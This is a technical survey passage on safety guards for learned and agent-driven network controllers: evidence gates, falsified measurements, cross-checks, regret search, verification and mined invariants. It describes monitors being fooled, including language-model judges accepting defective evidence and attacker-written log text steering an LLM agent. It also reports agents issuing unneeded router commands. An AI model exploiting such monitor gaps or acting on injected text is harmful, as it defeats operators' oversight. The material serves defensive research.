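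EvidenceNet also numbers the network's states. Each successful configuration command raises the number and invalidates all earlier observations. A gate accepts the task as complete only if every required observation is present, comes from the right router, is current and meets its condition. Acceptance also requires a positive verdict from a language model, but that verdict cannot override a failed check. The gate runs again immediately before submission, a kind of repeated check that AWS's enactors lacked.

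Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 command sequences from agents on small emulated networks. According to a separate evaluator, 32 produced the intended result and 13 did not. EvidenceNet reached the right decision in all 45 cases. A method that saw only the commands and the routers' immediate replies rejected all 45, so it let no failures through but was useless because it also rejected the 32 sequences that worked.

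They then tampered with the evidence and compared EvidenceNet with a method that judged only the content of the observations:

| Evidence | State of the network | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and current | Working | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Another record substituted | Working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
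| Collected before a fault | Faulty | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after a fault | Faulty | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The fixed checks alone gave the same results as the full system, so the language model added nothing here. It did no better in a test designed to show its value. Zhang and colleagues altered 24 sets of evidence in four ways that the gate's rules did not cover, such as including an observation that a later one contradicted. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24, while a simple program written to detect these defects rejected them all. Stronger models might notice more, but fixed rules are a better way to catch defects that are already known.

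The evidence also helped agents repair faults. In all nine runs with a deliberate configuration error, one round of repair restored the network. But each time, the agents sent commands to all three routers when only one was faulty. Every unnecessary command is another change whose effect somebody has to predict.

EvidenceNet detects a bad state after the network has entered it, so it can shorten a breach but not prevent one. The prototype has no staged rollout or rollback. It waits a fixed time for routes to settle, which may be too short. It queries the routers one after another, so its observations come from different moments, and it assumes that the routers report their state accurately.

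## False or manipulated measurements

Premise 4 of the guarantee requires the guard to measure the current state correctly. Suppose demand in the two-path network is 10 Gb/s, but a fault in the measuring software gives a reading of 5. The learned controller proposes to send 30 per cent over the upper path and 70 per cent over the lower one. The guard calculates that the paths will carry 1.5 and 3.5 Gb/s, within their limits of 8 and 4, so it approves the split. The lower path then receives 7 Gb/s, which exceeds its limit.

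False measurements can also mislead the learned controller alone. A guard with its own correct measurements may then still catch any bad proposal that breaks an invariant.

### Three systems that relied on traffic signals

In 2019, Meier and colleagues examined how attackers could mislead Blink, Pytheas and PCC. They simulated the attack on Blink and worked out the attacks on Pytheas and PCC from those systems' designs.

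Blink monitors 64 connections for each group of destination addresses and changes path when half of them resend packets. Anyone who can send traffic through the router can imitate this sign of failure. In a simulation with 105 malicious connections and 2,000 legitimate ones, about 5 per cent of connections were malicious, but after roughly 200 seconds they made up half of the monitored sample, enough to make Blink abandon a working path.

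An invariant on the output would often have missed this attack. *Blink* (Holterbach, Molero and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that reroutes only to neighbours compatible with the operator's policies. The new path can therefore be loop-free, lead to the destination and comply with policy, yet still be slower or pass through equipment that the attacker controls, which no reachability rule forbids. A capacity invariant would block the reroute if it overloaded the new path. A rule that keeps sensitive traffic off certain paths would also help, but only if the operator knew in advance which paths to exclude.

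Pytheas uses quality reports from viewers' devices to choose settings for video streams. It makes one decision for each group of similar viewers, such as those with the same internet provider. False reports from some members can make it lower the resolution for the whole group. An attacker who can slow traffic to one video site may also push entire groups to another site and overload it. A guard with data on each site's load and capacity could prevent the overload but not the lower resolution, which is a normal setting that the invariants have to allow.

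PCC picks its next sending rate by comparing throughput and losses when it tries slightly higher and lower rates. An attacker on the path can distort these results so that PCC never settles on the right rate and keeps swinging by up to 5 per cent in each direction. This matters little for a single sender, but if 1,000 senders averaging 10 Mb/s each send to the same destination and swing in step, their total varies between 9.5 and 10.5 Gb/s. A guard could cap the senders so that the peak fits a 10 Gb/s link, but the traffic would still fluctuate without breaking any limit.

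In all three cases, a capacity invariant can prevent overload, but only if the guard has correct figures for load and capacity.

### Wrong measurements without an attacker

Ordinary software faults also produce false measurements. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) examines every major outage over five years in a large cloud provider's wide-area network. Incorrect inputs to the central controller were the most common root cause, contributing to more than a third of the outages. In those cases the controller itself worked correctly. Verification and testing offer little protection against such faults because they check a system's output on the assumption that its inputs are right.

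*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these outages in detail. After an update, the software that assembles a map of the network did not always wait for every router to respond. The resulting map lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller computed the best paths for this map but could not fit all the traffic, which led to throttling and congestion. The map had passed the existing checks, which tested whether the whole map or any region was empty.

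A guard that used the same map would have tested the paths against the wrong capacities. In another outage, the controller received data on only part of the demand, and its routes caused severe congestion. A guard with an independent measurement of demand could have rejected those routes.

### Authentic data and truthful data

Data is authentic if it comes unaltered from its stated source, and truthful if it matches the actual state of the network. Encryption and digital signatures can establish that data is authentic, but not that it is truthful. For example, Krentsel and colleagues found a bug that made routers send some status messages twice, with one copy wrongly showing that no packets had arrived. The control software then removed working links from its map. Signatures would not have caught this error, because both copies did come from the router.

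Radio networks face this problem because phones supply many of the measurements their controllers use. A phone with valid credentials can send a false report that passes authentication. Al-Eryani points out that a phone's owner can also deliberately cause a poor radio condition, which the phone then reports truthfully. In that case the attacker has changed the state of the network rather than the measurement, so Premise 4 still holds. Safety then depends on whether the fallback can handle that state.

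Even an accurate record can contain text that an attacker wrote, and that text may steer a language-model agent's next proposal. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of cloud storage logs, which include file names and other text that visitors choose. It compares a language model reading such a log to one reading a document with hidden instructions.

Bilal and colleagues warn that a single falsified signal can steer an agent's diagnosis and its choice of remedy. They recommend checking signals against each other and taking independent measurements. The evidence is limited. They identify one direct test of manipulated measurements with agents that operate computer systems, and much of the other evidence comes from agents that use tools for other purposes.

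Agreement among agents does not show that their data is accurate. Al-Eryani built a trust score that compares each agent's report with what the other agents expect. When one of the five agents gave a wrong report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the underlying measurements were false, every agent drew the correct conclusion from them, and no score fell below 0.48 even as the network left the safe set. A guard that reads only agents' messages therefore does not protect against false data that misleads all of them consistently.

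### How many false channels a guard can tolerate

Al-Eryani's main theorem concerns the load-balancing loop from the earlier cell example, but with several cells. A channel is one stream of measurements, such as a load figure derived from phones in one cell or a counter inside a base station. An attacker can put arbitrary values on up to *q* channels and influence the learned controller. The guard has no information about which channels are false. It hands control to the fallback only after the state leaves the trigger set.

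With noise-free measurements, such a guard keeps the network safe against every attack of this kind if and only if the channels left after removing any 2*q* of them still determine the safety-relevant part of the state.

A single load measured by several counters shows why the number is 2*q* and not *q*. Suppose the load must stay below 1 and at most one counter is false. If two counters show 0.2 and 1.1, either could be false, so the guard can't tell whether the load is safe. If a third counter also shows 0.2, the load must be safe, because a load of 1.1 would require two false counters. The guard therefore needs three counters to tolerate one false reading and five to tolerate two.

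The same reasoning applies to more complex systems. Two possible states can both fit the readings if each requires no more than *q* channels to be false. The two sets of false channels may differ, so together they can include up to 2*q* channels. Only the remaining channels can show which state is real.

The channels can measure different things. Load moves between neighbouring cells, so a series of readings from one cell also provides information about the cells around it. A ring of six cells with six phone-based channels and two base-station counters can tolerate one false channel. The guard can infer the state of cells it does not measure directly only if its model of how load moves is correct, so premise 4 depends on premise 3.

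The guard needs to determine only the part of the state that its invariants concern. If only one cell matters for safety, the same ring tolerates two false channels, and if only the total load matters, it tolerates three. But an invariant on the total permits one cell to be badly overloaded while others are nearly idle, so a designer should narrow an invariant this way only if the omitted conditions don't matter.

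The theorem assumes that the learned controller can bring the network into a state that the remaining channels do not reveal. Without this assumption, having too few channels does not prove that an attack can succeed. In the six-cell ring, the controller could reach the hidden state if it could adjust three or more cells, but not if it could adjust only one or two. Limits on a controller's actions may therefore protect a network whose measurements fail the condition. The other half of the theorem does not need this assumption. If the channels meet the condition, the guard can reconstruct the safety-relevant state and act on it.

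### Acting on the worst possible state

When the condition fails, the same readings may fit both a safe state and an unsafe one. To stay safe, a cautious guard then makes false refusals, which here are needless switches to the fallback. Al-Eryani calls this a tradeoff between safety and availability, where availability means that the learned controller can keep running.

Al-Eryani compared five guards in a simulation of one attack without measurement noise. As before, a deviation above 1 is outside the safe set.

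| How the guard uses the readings | Fallback takes over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one possible state, selected by the attacker | Never | 52.9 |
| Finds the single state that best fits all readings | Step 14 | 0.770 |
| Switches when the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| Switches when the worst possible state leaves the trigger set | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| Uses the worst possible state, but from an outdated estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

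The guard that acted on the worst possible state kept the network safe and left the learned controller in charge for eight steps longer than the most cautious guard. Its safety does not depend on guessing which channels are false, because as long as the true state is among those it considers, the worst of them is at least as bad.

The last row shows that this method also needs an up-to-date estimate. The guard reconstructs the network's state at the start of a series of consecutive readings, so it has to project that estimate forward to the present before comparing it with the trigger set. The best-fit guard also prevented a breach, but one simulated attack is weak evidence that it would do so in general.

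Even the worst-case guard cannot stop an attacker from forcing a switch to the fallback. If the fallback carries 30 per cent less traffic than the learned controller, the attacker can cause that loss at will. An operator who expects such attacks needs a fallback that users can tolerate for long periods.

Noise weakens the guarantee. Al-Eryani's basic model uses Gaussian noise, in which very large errors are rare but always possible, so no number of channels gives certainty. The guard must rule out states that fit the readings too poorly, and it occasionally rules out the true one. The network may then become unsafe, so the risk depends on how often the guard makes this mistake. Noise does not help a guard with too few channels, because states that are indistinguishable without noise remain indistinguishable with it.

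If the noise has a known maximum, the worst-case guard can keep the true state among those it considers, and noise reduces only availability. Let *v* be the maximum noise over the period the guard uses. Let *γ* measure how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in the safety-relevant state, after removal of whichever 2*q* channels leave the weakest response. Two states that fit the same readings can then differ by at most

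*D* = 2*v*/*γ*.

Suppose the guard switches when the worst possible deviation exceeds 0.30, and the operator wants the learned controller to run whenever the true deviation is at most 0.20. Then *D* must be at most 0.10. In one of Al-Eryani's configurations, where *γ* is 0.913, *D* is 0.066 when *v* = 0.03, which is small enough. But *D* rises to 0.219 when *v* = 0.1, so the guard may interrupt the controller when the true state is well within the permitted range.

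An operator should therefore consider how clearly the channels reveal the state, as well as how many may be false. Al-Eryani estimated the six-cell model from 400 samples of its output, with an error of about 0.14 per cent. An exact test on the estimated model gave the number of tolerable false channels as three instead of the correct one, although *γ* had hardly changed. The small error had made some hidden states visible in theory, but far too faintly to detect in practice. When the test required *γ* to be at least 0.001, it again gave the correct answer.

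### Counters that phones cannot alter

A base station can count how much of its radio capacity is in use and how many connections it has admitted. Phones can influence these counters by generating real traffic, but they cannot write false values to them. Al-Eryani calculated how many false channels the guard could tolerate as the number of such trusted counters increased:

| Trusted counters | False channels may be anywhere | False channels only among the six from phones |
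|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three trusted counters, the guard can tolerate six false channels instead of two if only phone channels can be false. The three counters are enough to determine the state of all six cells, so the guard can check whether the network is safe without phone reports. With only two trusted counters, it still needs some information from phones, so limiting false channels to phones does not raise the number it can tolerate.

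This is the most effective remedy because operators don't need to work out which phones are honest. They can also check before deployment whether their trusted counters are sufficient. Al-Eryani's faster method for this check took about three minutes for a simulated network of 500 cells.

The number of false channels the guard can tolerate also depends on where the counters are placed. In one comparison, the guard tolerated two false channels when two counters were in adjacent cells, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring. The reverse could be true in a different network, so an operator has to calculate the best placement instead of just spreading the counters out.

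The exact numbers apply to a linearised model, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Real cells are not linear, and their load changes abruptly as connections start and end. Al-Eryani presents the mechanism, rather than the numbers, as the finding. The theorem assumes that the same channels stay false throughout an attack, and it does not cover an attacker who controls the base station. The method that reconstructed the state in the experiments was too slow for a near-real-time radio loop.

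Some measurements are only partly open to forgery. A base station may correctly calculate an average from phone reports, some of which are false. Al-Eryani extends the analysis to such cases by setting a limit on how far an attacker can move each channel. In one configuration, the guard could tolerate a shift of up to 0.129 on every phone-based channel at once. An operator could use such a figure as a design requirement, perhaps by limiting how much any one phone can contribute to an average.

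### Cross-checks and independent probes

Wide-area networks already have many counters whose readings overlap. If one router sends 60 units of traffic over a link, the router at the other end should receive about 60. The total traffic entering a router should roughly equal the total leaving it. Suppose the two ends of a link report 60 and 40. If the receiving router gets another 20 units over its other link and sends out 50 and 30 units, the correct value is 50 + 30 − 20 = 60.

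CrossCheck uses these relations to find and correct faulty counters. It takes a weighted vote among several estimates of the load on each link. It then predicts the loads by tracing the controller's demand figures along the network's paths, and compares these predictions with the corrected loads. A faulty counter usually causes disagreement in a few places, while false demand figures cause it along entire paths. In the network that Krentsel and colleagues studied, CrossCheck rejected the demand figures if the predicted and corrected loads agreed to within about 5.6 per cent on no more than 71.4 per cent of the links.

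In a four-week trial, CrossCheck ran beside the working network but could not affect its traffic. It raised no false alarms and detected the only known input fault, a software bug that doubled all the demand figures in one copy of a database. The existing checks had missed the fault, and staff took most of three days to notice it. In simulations based on the same network, CrossCheck detected every case in which at least 5 per cent of total demand was missing, and it raised no false alarms with up to 30 per cent of the counters corrupted.

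Each check took about 10 seconds. That is fast enough for a controller that computes new routes every few minutes, but too slow for a radio loop or a system like Blink.

These tests covered software faults, not deliberate attacks. An attacker who controls enough counters could choose false values that agree with each other, just as consistent false data misled the agents in Al-Eryani's experiment. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck can repair any corruption confined to the counters of a single link if the demand and path data are correct, but they give no similar guarantee for coordinated corruption across the network. Cross-checks are still useful against attackers who can only send traffic, because they cannot write to the routers' counters.

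A guard can also gather new evidence by sending probes. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that neighbouring routers exchange small test packets to confirm that a link works. For Blink, a probe over the old path could show that the path had not failed. Waiting for the reply would delay the response to a real failure, but if the alternative path satisfies the invariants, the guard could let Blink switch at once and move the traffic back if the probe succeeds. A false alarm would then cause only a short detour, although the guard would need to limit how often an attacker could trigger one.

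Probes offer less protection against an attacker on the path. Meier and colleagues note that such an attacker could delay or drop the probes that the RON system uses to choose routes. They also suggest plausibility checks suited to each system. Blink could compare the timing of resent packets with the pattern a real failure would produce. Pytheas could handle a few unusually poor reports separately when most of the group has good service. Such checks make deception harder, but they can also cause a system to ignore a real fault that affects only a few users.

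When a measurement fails a check, Krentsel and colleagues leave the response to the operator, who might use the last valid input or alert an engineer. But the last valid input may be out of date. A more cautious option is to accept only proposals that satisfy the invariants for every plausible value of the measurement.

Suppose the guard in the example at the start of this section has two demand readings, 5 and 10 Gb/s, and cannot determine which is correct. It would reject the split of 30 and 70 per cent, because a demand of 10 Gb/s would overload the lower path. It could accept a split of 60 and 40 per cent, which keeps both paths within their limits at either demand.

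## Harm that breaks no stated rule

Even if premises 1 to 4 hold, so that the network never breaks an invariant, a sender on an otherwise empty 100 Mb/s link could still transmit at only 6 Mb/s. The guard would not intervene, because no packets loop, no link is overloaded and every destination stays reachable, but users would wait far longer than necessary. Premise 5, that the invariants state everything that matters, would therefore be false in this network.

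The congestion controller Sage can fail in this way. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* presents ReGuard, a system that searches for such failures and tries to prevent them. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, Sage cut its rate sharply in response to each loss. Its throughput was 94 per cent lower than that of BBR, a conventional congestion controller, under the same conditions.

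The fairness invariant from the earlier example would not help, because it reserves capacity for each flow and Sage leaves the reserved capacity unused. An invariant that set a minimum sending rate would prevent the failure on this link but cause harm on a link that really was congested.

### Measuring avoidable failure

Poor performance does not prove that a controller made a mistake, because some conditions are bad for every controller. ReGuard therefore looks for high regret, the gap between what the controller achieved and what was achievable. For a scenario *e*, which is a sequence of network conditions over time, the regret is

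*R*(*e*) = *J*(*π*\*; *e*) − *J*(*π*; *e*),

where *J* is the expected total reward, *π* is the learned controller and *π*\* is the best policy for that scenario among a set of reference policies. Suppose the best policy scores 5 during a near-total outage and the learned controller scores 4, while on a lossy link they score 90 and 30. A search for the lowest score would return the outage, where little could have gone better. A search for the highest regret returns the lossy link.

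Finding the best possible policy for every scenario would take too long, so ReGuard uses substitutes. For Sage, it runs BBR and two other conventional controllers under identical conditions and takes the best result. A better policy than these three may exist, so the measured regret is a lower bound on the true regret. The scenario ReGuard returns is provably within *ε* + *δ* of the worst case, where *ε* is the shortfall of the search and *δ* is the shortfall of the substitutes in the worst scenario. The proof gives no value for either, so an operator cannot tell from it how much worse the true worst case might be.

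ReGuard found scenarios in which three learned controllers, Sage, Park and Pensieve, did 43 to 64 per cent worse than their references. The average gap was 63.8 per cent for Sage and 43.5 per cent for Park, which assigns incoming jobs to servers. The paper gives Pensieve's average gap on a logarithmic scale. On ordinary traffic, the gaps for Sage and Park were only 1.7 and 0.3 per cent, so a conventional evaluation would have missed the problem.

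Park failed when a stream of small jobs followed a short burst of large ones. It sent 97.3 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers, whereas a simple rule that picks the server likely to finish first sent 81.1 per cent of them to fast servers. Across all the scenarios that ReGuard generated for Park, at least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of decisions.

A guard cannot use regret itself as an invariant, because regret compares two runs under the same conditions and a guard in a working network observes only one. Like the leak between two tenants, regret depends on what would have happened otherwise.

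### Rules learned from the failures

ReGuard instead turns the failures it has found into rules about states that the controller can observe. It compares the learned controller's decisions with those of the successful reference policy and gives each state one of three labels: leave the action alone, back off or push harder. A rule-learning program then looks for combinations of conditions that predict the label. Each condition compares a measurement with its usual range on ordinary traffic. For example, one of Park's rules reports a risk when all of the following hold:

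- the new job is among the smallest quarter of jobs;
- the load is spread unevenly across the servers;
- slow server 1 has noticeably more work than the least busy server;
- fast server 9 would have little work even after taking the job.

Further rules then determine which servers Park may use, and the job goes to the permitted server that Park ranks highest. For Sage, a rule moves the chosen action up or down by a fixed step. If no rule matches, the controller's action takes effect unchanged.

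The first set of rules closed 85 per cent of the gap for Pensieve, 80 per cent for Sage and 79 per cent for Park. ReGuard then searched for new failures of the protected controllers, added them to its data and learned the rules again. After three such rounds, Sage's average gap fell from 63.8 to 3.8 per cent. The rules also slightly improved results on ordinary traffic, whereas retraining Sage on difficult scenarios made its gap on ordinary traffic up to 15 times larger. The rules are fast enough for Sage, which makes a decision every 10 milliseconds. Its decisions took about half of that time with the rules and 41 per cent without them.

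The protection also helped against failures that other tools had found, but unevenly. It closed 98.5 per cent of Sage's gap on one set of these failures, but only 36 per cent of Park's gap and 22 per cent of Pensieve's on another.

These rules resemble a guard's constraints, but they are not invariants, because nobody fixed them in advance and they change with every round of learning. They also describe the weaknesses of one trained model, so an operator who retrains Sage has to learn the rules again, while a rule against forwarding loops applies to any controller. Most importantly, the proof by induction does not cover them, because each rule adjusts an action in a direction that helped in earlier scenarios without establishing that the next state will be acceptable. Their advantage is that they reduce a kind of harm that no operator had described beforehand.

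### Searching a trained policy for violations

ReGuard looks for bad behaviour before deployment by running the controller and observing the results. Another way is to analyse the trained neural network mathematically. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that uses such analysis to check requirements on how a controller should respond to its measurements.

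Let *N*(*x*) be the neural network's output for input *x*. The designer gives a condition *P* that describes the relevant inputs and a condition *Q* that describes bad outputs. The tool determines whether any *x* satisfies both *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)). If none does, the tool has proved the requirement for all the inputs that *P* describes, even if there are infinitely many. Otherwise it returns an input that breaks the requirement.

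Many requirements concern several decisions in a row. To check *k* decisions, whiRL joins *k* copies of the neural network and adds constraints that link each input to the previous one. The controller's input usually contains its recent measurements, so the next input must contain the same measurements shifted by one place, with the oldest dropped and a new one added.

Eliyahu and colleagues checked Pensieve and Aurora, a learned congestion controller with only 48 neurons. "Excellent conditions" means no packet loss and a delay within 1 per cent of the minimum. "Heavy loss" means that at least half of packets are lost despite low delay.

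| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, do not stay at the same rate forever | No violation in up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | Violated by a cycle of 2 steps |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, lower the rate at once | Violated in 1 step |
| Aurora | Under heavy loss, eventually lower the rate | No violation in up to 8 steps |
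| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, eventually leave the lowest quality | Violated at every length from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | If downloads are slow and the buffer is almost empty, eventually choose the lowest quality | No violation in 2 to 8 steps |

In the second row, Aurora kept lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reached the minimum, and stayed there. Sage failed in much the same way on the lossy link, and no invariant about loops, reachability or capacity would prevent this. A third system, which schedules jobs in a computing cluster, broke three of four requirements. For instance, it could choose to start a job when no processor capacity or memory was free.

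More training did not fix the violations. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated the checks during Aurora's seven training episodes. The two requirements that the finished controller met already held after the first episode, and the other two never held. The researchers suspect that the reward causes the violations because it penalises some outcomes heavily and others hardly at all. Pensieve, for example, loses a lot of reward when a video stalls, which would explain why it avoids high quality on a slow connection and why it can stay at the lowest quality on a fast one.

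The results apply to modified versions of these systems. The tool handles only certain kinds of neural network, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced part of Aurora's design and retrained it. They also made the other two controllers deterministic, although the originals sample their actions from a probability distribution. Some violations may never occur in practice, because the constraints allow almost any new measurement to follow an action. The results could also change if the designer defined excellent conditions slightly differently.

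The largest obstacle is computing time, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons times the number of steps. Checking the fourth requirement in the table took seconds for up to three steps and hours for seven or eight, and did not finish within a day for nine. A result for eight steps does not rule out a violation in a longer run.

With whiRL, the designer must think of each requirement, so the tool has the same gap as a list of invariants. ReGuard can find failures that nobody had thought of, but only those that lower the reward. If the reward is wrong, as when a controller improves its delay score by losing traffic, ReGuard may count the harm as success.

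### Training towards a stated requirement

A verifier that returns only "satisfied" or "violated" does little to help a designer improve the controller. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) made the verifier part of the training. The published version, from 2026, is called *Canopy*.

They applied it to Orca, a learned congestion controller that corrects the window proposed by a conventional one. Orca's neural network outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies the conventional window by 2<sup>2*a*</sup>, so the corrected window is between a quarter and four times the original. The first requirement is that the window must not grow if recent queueing delays have all been high, and must not shrink if they have all been low. A second requirement limits the effect of measurement noise, so that an error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay may change the window by at most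 1 per cent.

At each training step, the verifier takes a whole range of possible delays instead of a single value. It passes the range through the neural network layer by layer and obtains a range that is certain to contain every possible output. It then calculates what share of that range complies with the requirement. Suppose delays are high and the window could change by anything from −2 to +8 packets. Only the part from −2 to 0 complies, which is 2 out of 10, so the verifier's reward is 0.2. A controller that narrows the range to between −2 and +2 earns 0.5, although it still does not comply. The total reward is

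(1 − *λ*) × ordinary reward + *λ* × verifier's reward,

and the main experiments used *λ* = 0.25.

Yang and colleagues divided the range of delays into 50 parts and counted a decision as fully certified if they could prove that the requirement held in every part. When delays were high, 50 to 66 per cent of decisions were fully certified, 2.2 to 3.6 times as many as with the original Orca. A separate controller trained for the noise requirement reached 44 to 70 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent for Orca. Orca's own training, which aimed for good average results, raised the ordinary reward but reduced compliance with the delay requirement.

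The new controllers also did well in ordinary tests. Their 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5 per cent of measurements exceed, was 7 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's, depending on the network. On links with large buffers and fast-changing capacity, however, the controller used 7.5 per cent less of the available bandwidth. Training was also slower, at 6.2 rounds per second compared with 29.6.

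Between a third and a half of the high-delay decisions still had no certificate. Some of these may have been acceptable, because the verifier overestimates the range of outputs. But the method only rewards compliance and does not enforce it, so the controller can still violate a requirement if doing so improves performance enough. The method also considers one decision at a time, so it cannot express a requirement such as "eventually raise the rate", which would need a model of how the network responds.

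A guard could enforce the delay requirement with certainty by comparing the new window with the previous one and undoing any increase while delays are high. Training is still useful, because a controller that rarely proposes such increases depends less on the guard. But a guard that sees only the proposal cannot check the noise requirement, which concerns what the controller would have done with slightly different measurements.

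### Switching when inputs look unfamiliar

All these methods need either a stated requirement or a set of known failures. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a guard that needs neither. It monitors how uncertain the learned controller's decisions are and hands control to a simple default policy when the uncertainty stays high. They tested three signs of uncertainty:

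- **Unfamiliar inputs:** a program trained on past measurements reports that recent ones look different.
- **Disagreement about actions:** five controllers, trained in the same way from different random starting points, recommend different actions.
- **Disagreement about value:** five estimates of the future reward, also trained from different starting points, diverge.

The learned controller was Pensieve, and the default policy chose video quality mainly from the amount of video in the player's buffer. Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks and four artificial. Pensieve beat the default policy every time it was tested on the kind of conditions it had trained on. Across all 30 combinations in which training and test conditions differed, Pensieve usually did worse than the default, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

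Using any of the three signs improved Pensieve's mean, median and worst results across the 30 combinations. Watching for unfamiliar inputs gave the best mean and the best worst case. Watching for disagreement about actions was the least useful, and its mean result was still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that equally good controllers may prefer different actions, which would make disagreement common even in familiar conditions.

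In familiar conditions, the guarded versions did better than the default policy but worse than Pensieve alone, because the guard sometimes switched to the default policy needlessly. A less sensitive guard would reduce this loss but react later, or not at all, when conditions had changed.

Later systems tie intervention more closely to expected harm. DeRAN, the radio controller described earlier, switches to a stored action when a neural network estimates a high risk. ReGuard keeps the controller and adjusts its action only in states that resemble known failures. ReGuard's method avoids many needless interventions, but it lacks the main advantage of the 2020 proposal, which could react to untested conditions. Neither approach covers everything, since an unfamiliar input may be harmless and a controller may fail on a familiar one.

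### A rule that prevents one harm and may admit another

Adding a rule for every newly discovered harm can create new gaps. For example, Lyu, Yu and Catudal (2026), in *Safeguard*, consider an automated defence that blocks suspicious senders and sometimes blocks a legitimate user by mistake. Their remedy is a fixed rule that overrides the defence by exempting any host that has connected to a particular known-good port on the server.

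The experiment used a network of one switch and four hosts, two of which acted as attackers. The defence marked a host as malicious if it opened connections in rapid succession, contacted more than three ports or contacted more than two addresses. The defence blocked a legitimate host unless the exemption was applied.

The test used no trained model. Lyu and colleagues had planned to use a learned classifier but could not reproduce or run the ones they considered, so they used the three fixed signatures and deliberately made them too strict. The experiment therefore shows that the exemption works as written, but not how often a learned defence would block legitimate users or how many of those users the rule would protect.

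They also did not test whether an attacker could gain the exemption, which the rule as described seems to allow. An attacker could make one normal connection to the permitted port and then scan the rest of the network without the defence checking the scan. A legitimate computer would also keep its exemption if malware later took it over.

A guard that enforces only this rule would report no violations during such an attack, because no known-good host would be blocked. The rule wrongly treats a single past connection as evidence about everything the host does afterwards. A narrower rule could protect only the connection to the permitted port and let the defence act on the host's other traffic. Lyu and colleagues suggest requiring a certificate or a ticket, which would make the exemption harder to obtain but would not help against a compromised computer that already holds the certificate or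 ticket.

Even under the narrower rule, attackers can flood the permitted port, and the defence must then either block some connections that look legitimate or let the server slow down for everyone. No verifier can decide which harm is worse, so the operator has to.

### Where invariants come from

People write most invariants. Some follow directly from an operator's policies, such as the rule that visitors' laptops must not reach the payroll server. Others come from experience. *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers write tests based on past outages and their own knowledge of which behaviour matters. A list made this way protects best against the kinds of failure that have already happened.

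Programs can also extract candidate rules from data. Concord, a 2026 system, learns rules, called contracts, from network configurations. *Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (Hè, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Autogram, a system that extracts rules from traffic measurements. It looks for relationships such as "the total traffic leaving a router equals the sum of the traffic on its outgoing links".

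A large network has too many counters to test every combination, so earlier tools needed an expert to describe which kinds of counters could be related. Autogram gives this task to a language model, which sees the names and descriptions of the counters but none of the measurements. The rest of the process uses fixed procedures:

1. The language model writes a grammar, a compact description of the permitted types of rules.
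2. A program lists every rule that the grammar allows.
3. A logical solver removes rules that are trivial or contradictory.
4. A statistical test measures how often each remaining rule holds.
5. If the result lacks rules that the operator already trusts, the language model widens the grammar and the process starts again.

The language model can therefore cause Autogram to overlook a rule, but it cannot insert one that the data do not support.

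Real measurements are never exact, so Autogram accepts small differences between the two sides of a rule. The relative error is the difference divided by the larger side. If a router reports 100 units of outgoing traffic and its links report 97, the error is 3 per cent. Autogram uses 70 per cent of the data to set each rule's tolerance, which can be at most 5 per cent, and the rest to measure how often the rule holds. Hè and colleagues tested Autogram on public data and on a large working network. Autogram found every rule that experts had written, along with some new ones.

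Such rules are well suited to checking measurements, and CrossCheck, described earlier, becomes more accurate with each independent relationship it can use. The rules are less suited to approving or refusing a controller's proposals. One rule, which compares the traffic entering at a router with the recorded demand, held in only 68.6 per cent of the test data. A guard that refused every proposal when this rule failed would stop the controller almost a third of the time.

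Like any rule learned from data, a mined rule may describe only past behaviour. If visitors' laptops have been able to reach the payroll server for years because of a mistake, no mined rule will forbid it, and a mining program might even produce a rule that the connection should exist. So although mining saves an engineer from having to think of every rule, the engineer still has to review each one and decide whether it matters before a guard enforces it.

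### How much of a network the checks exercise

An operator can also measure what the existing checks leave out. Xu and colleagues built NetCov, a tool that identifies the lines of a network's configuration that a set of tests covers. A line counts as covered if a test examines it directly or if it contributed to a route that a test examines.

Suppose router 1 learns a route to a block of addresses from router 2, and a test confirms that router 1 has the route. The test covers the configuration lines that connect the two routers and the line on router 2 that announces the addresses. If router 1 also has a line that blocks a different set of addresses, the test does not cover it and would still pass if someone deleted it.

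On Internet2, the American research network, three tests from previous research covered only 26 per cent of the configuration. Adding three more tests, based on NetCov's report of uncovered lines, raised coverage to 43 per cent, still less than half. Computing coverage took at most 1.2 hours for the largest network in the study, which had over two million forwarding rules.

Checking every forwarding rule can still miss a harmful configuration change. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, tests that covered all the forwarding rules left more than half of the configuration lines untested. Many lines affect forwarding only after a failure or when another network announces certain routes. If an agent edits one of these lines, the forwarding rules stay the same at first, so the edit passes a guard such as VeriFlow, which checks only the current rules. The harm appears when a link fails, perhaps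 months later.

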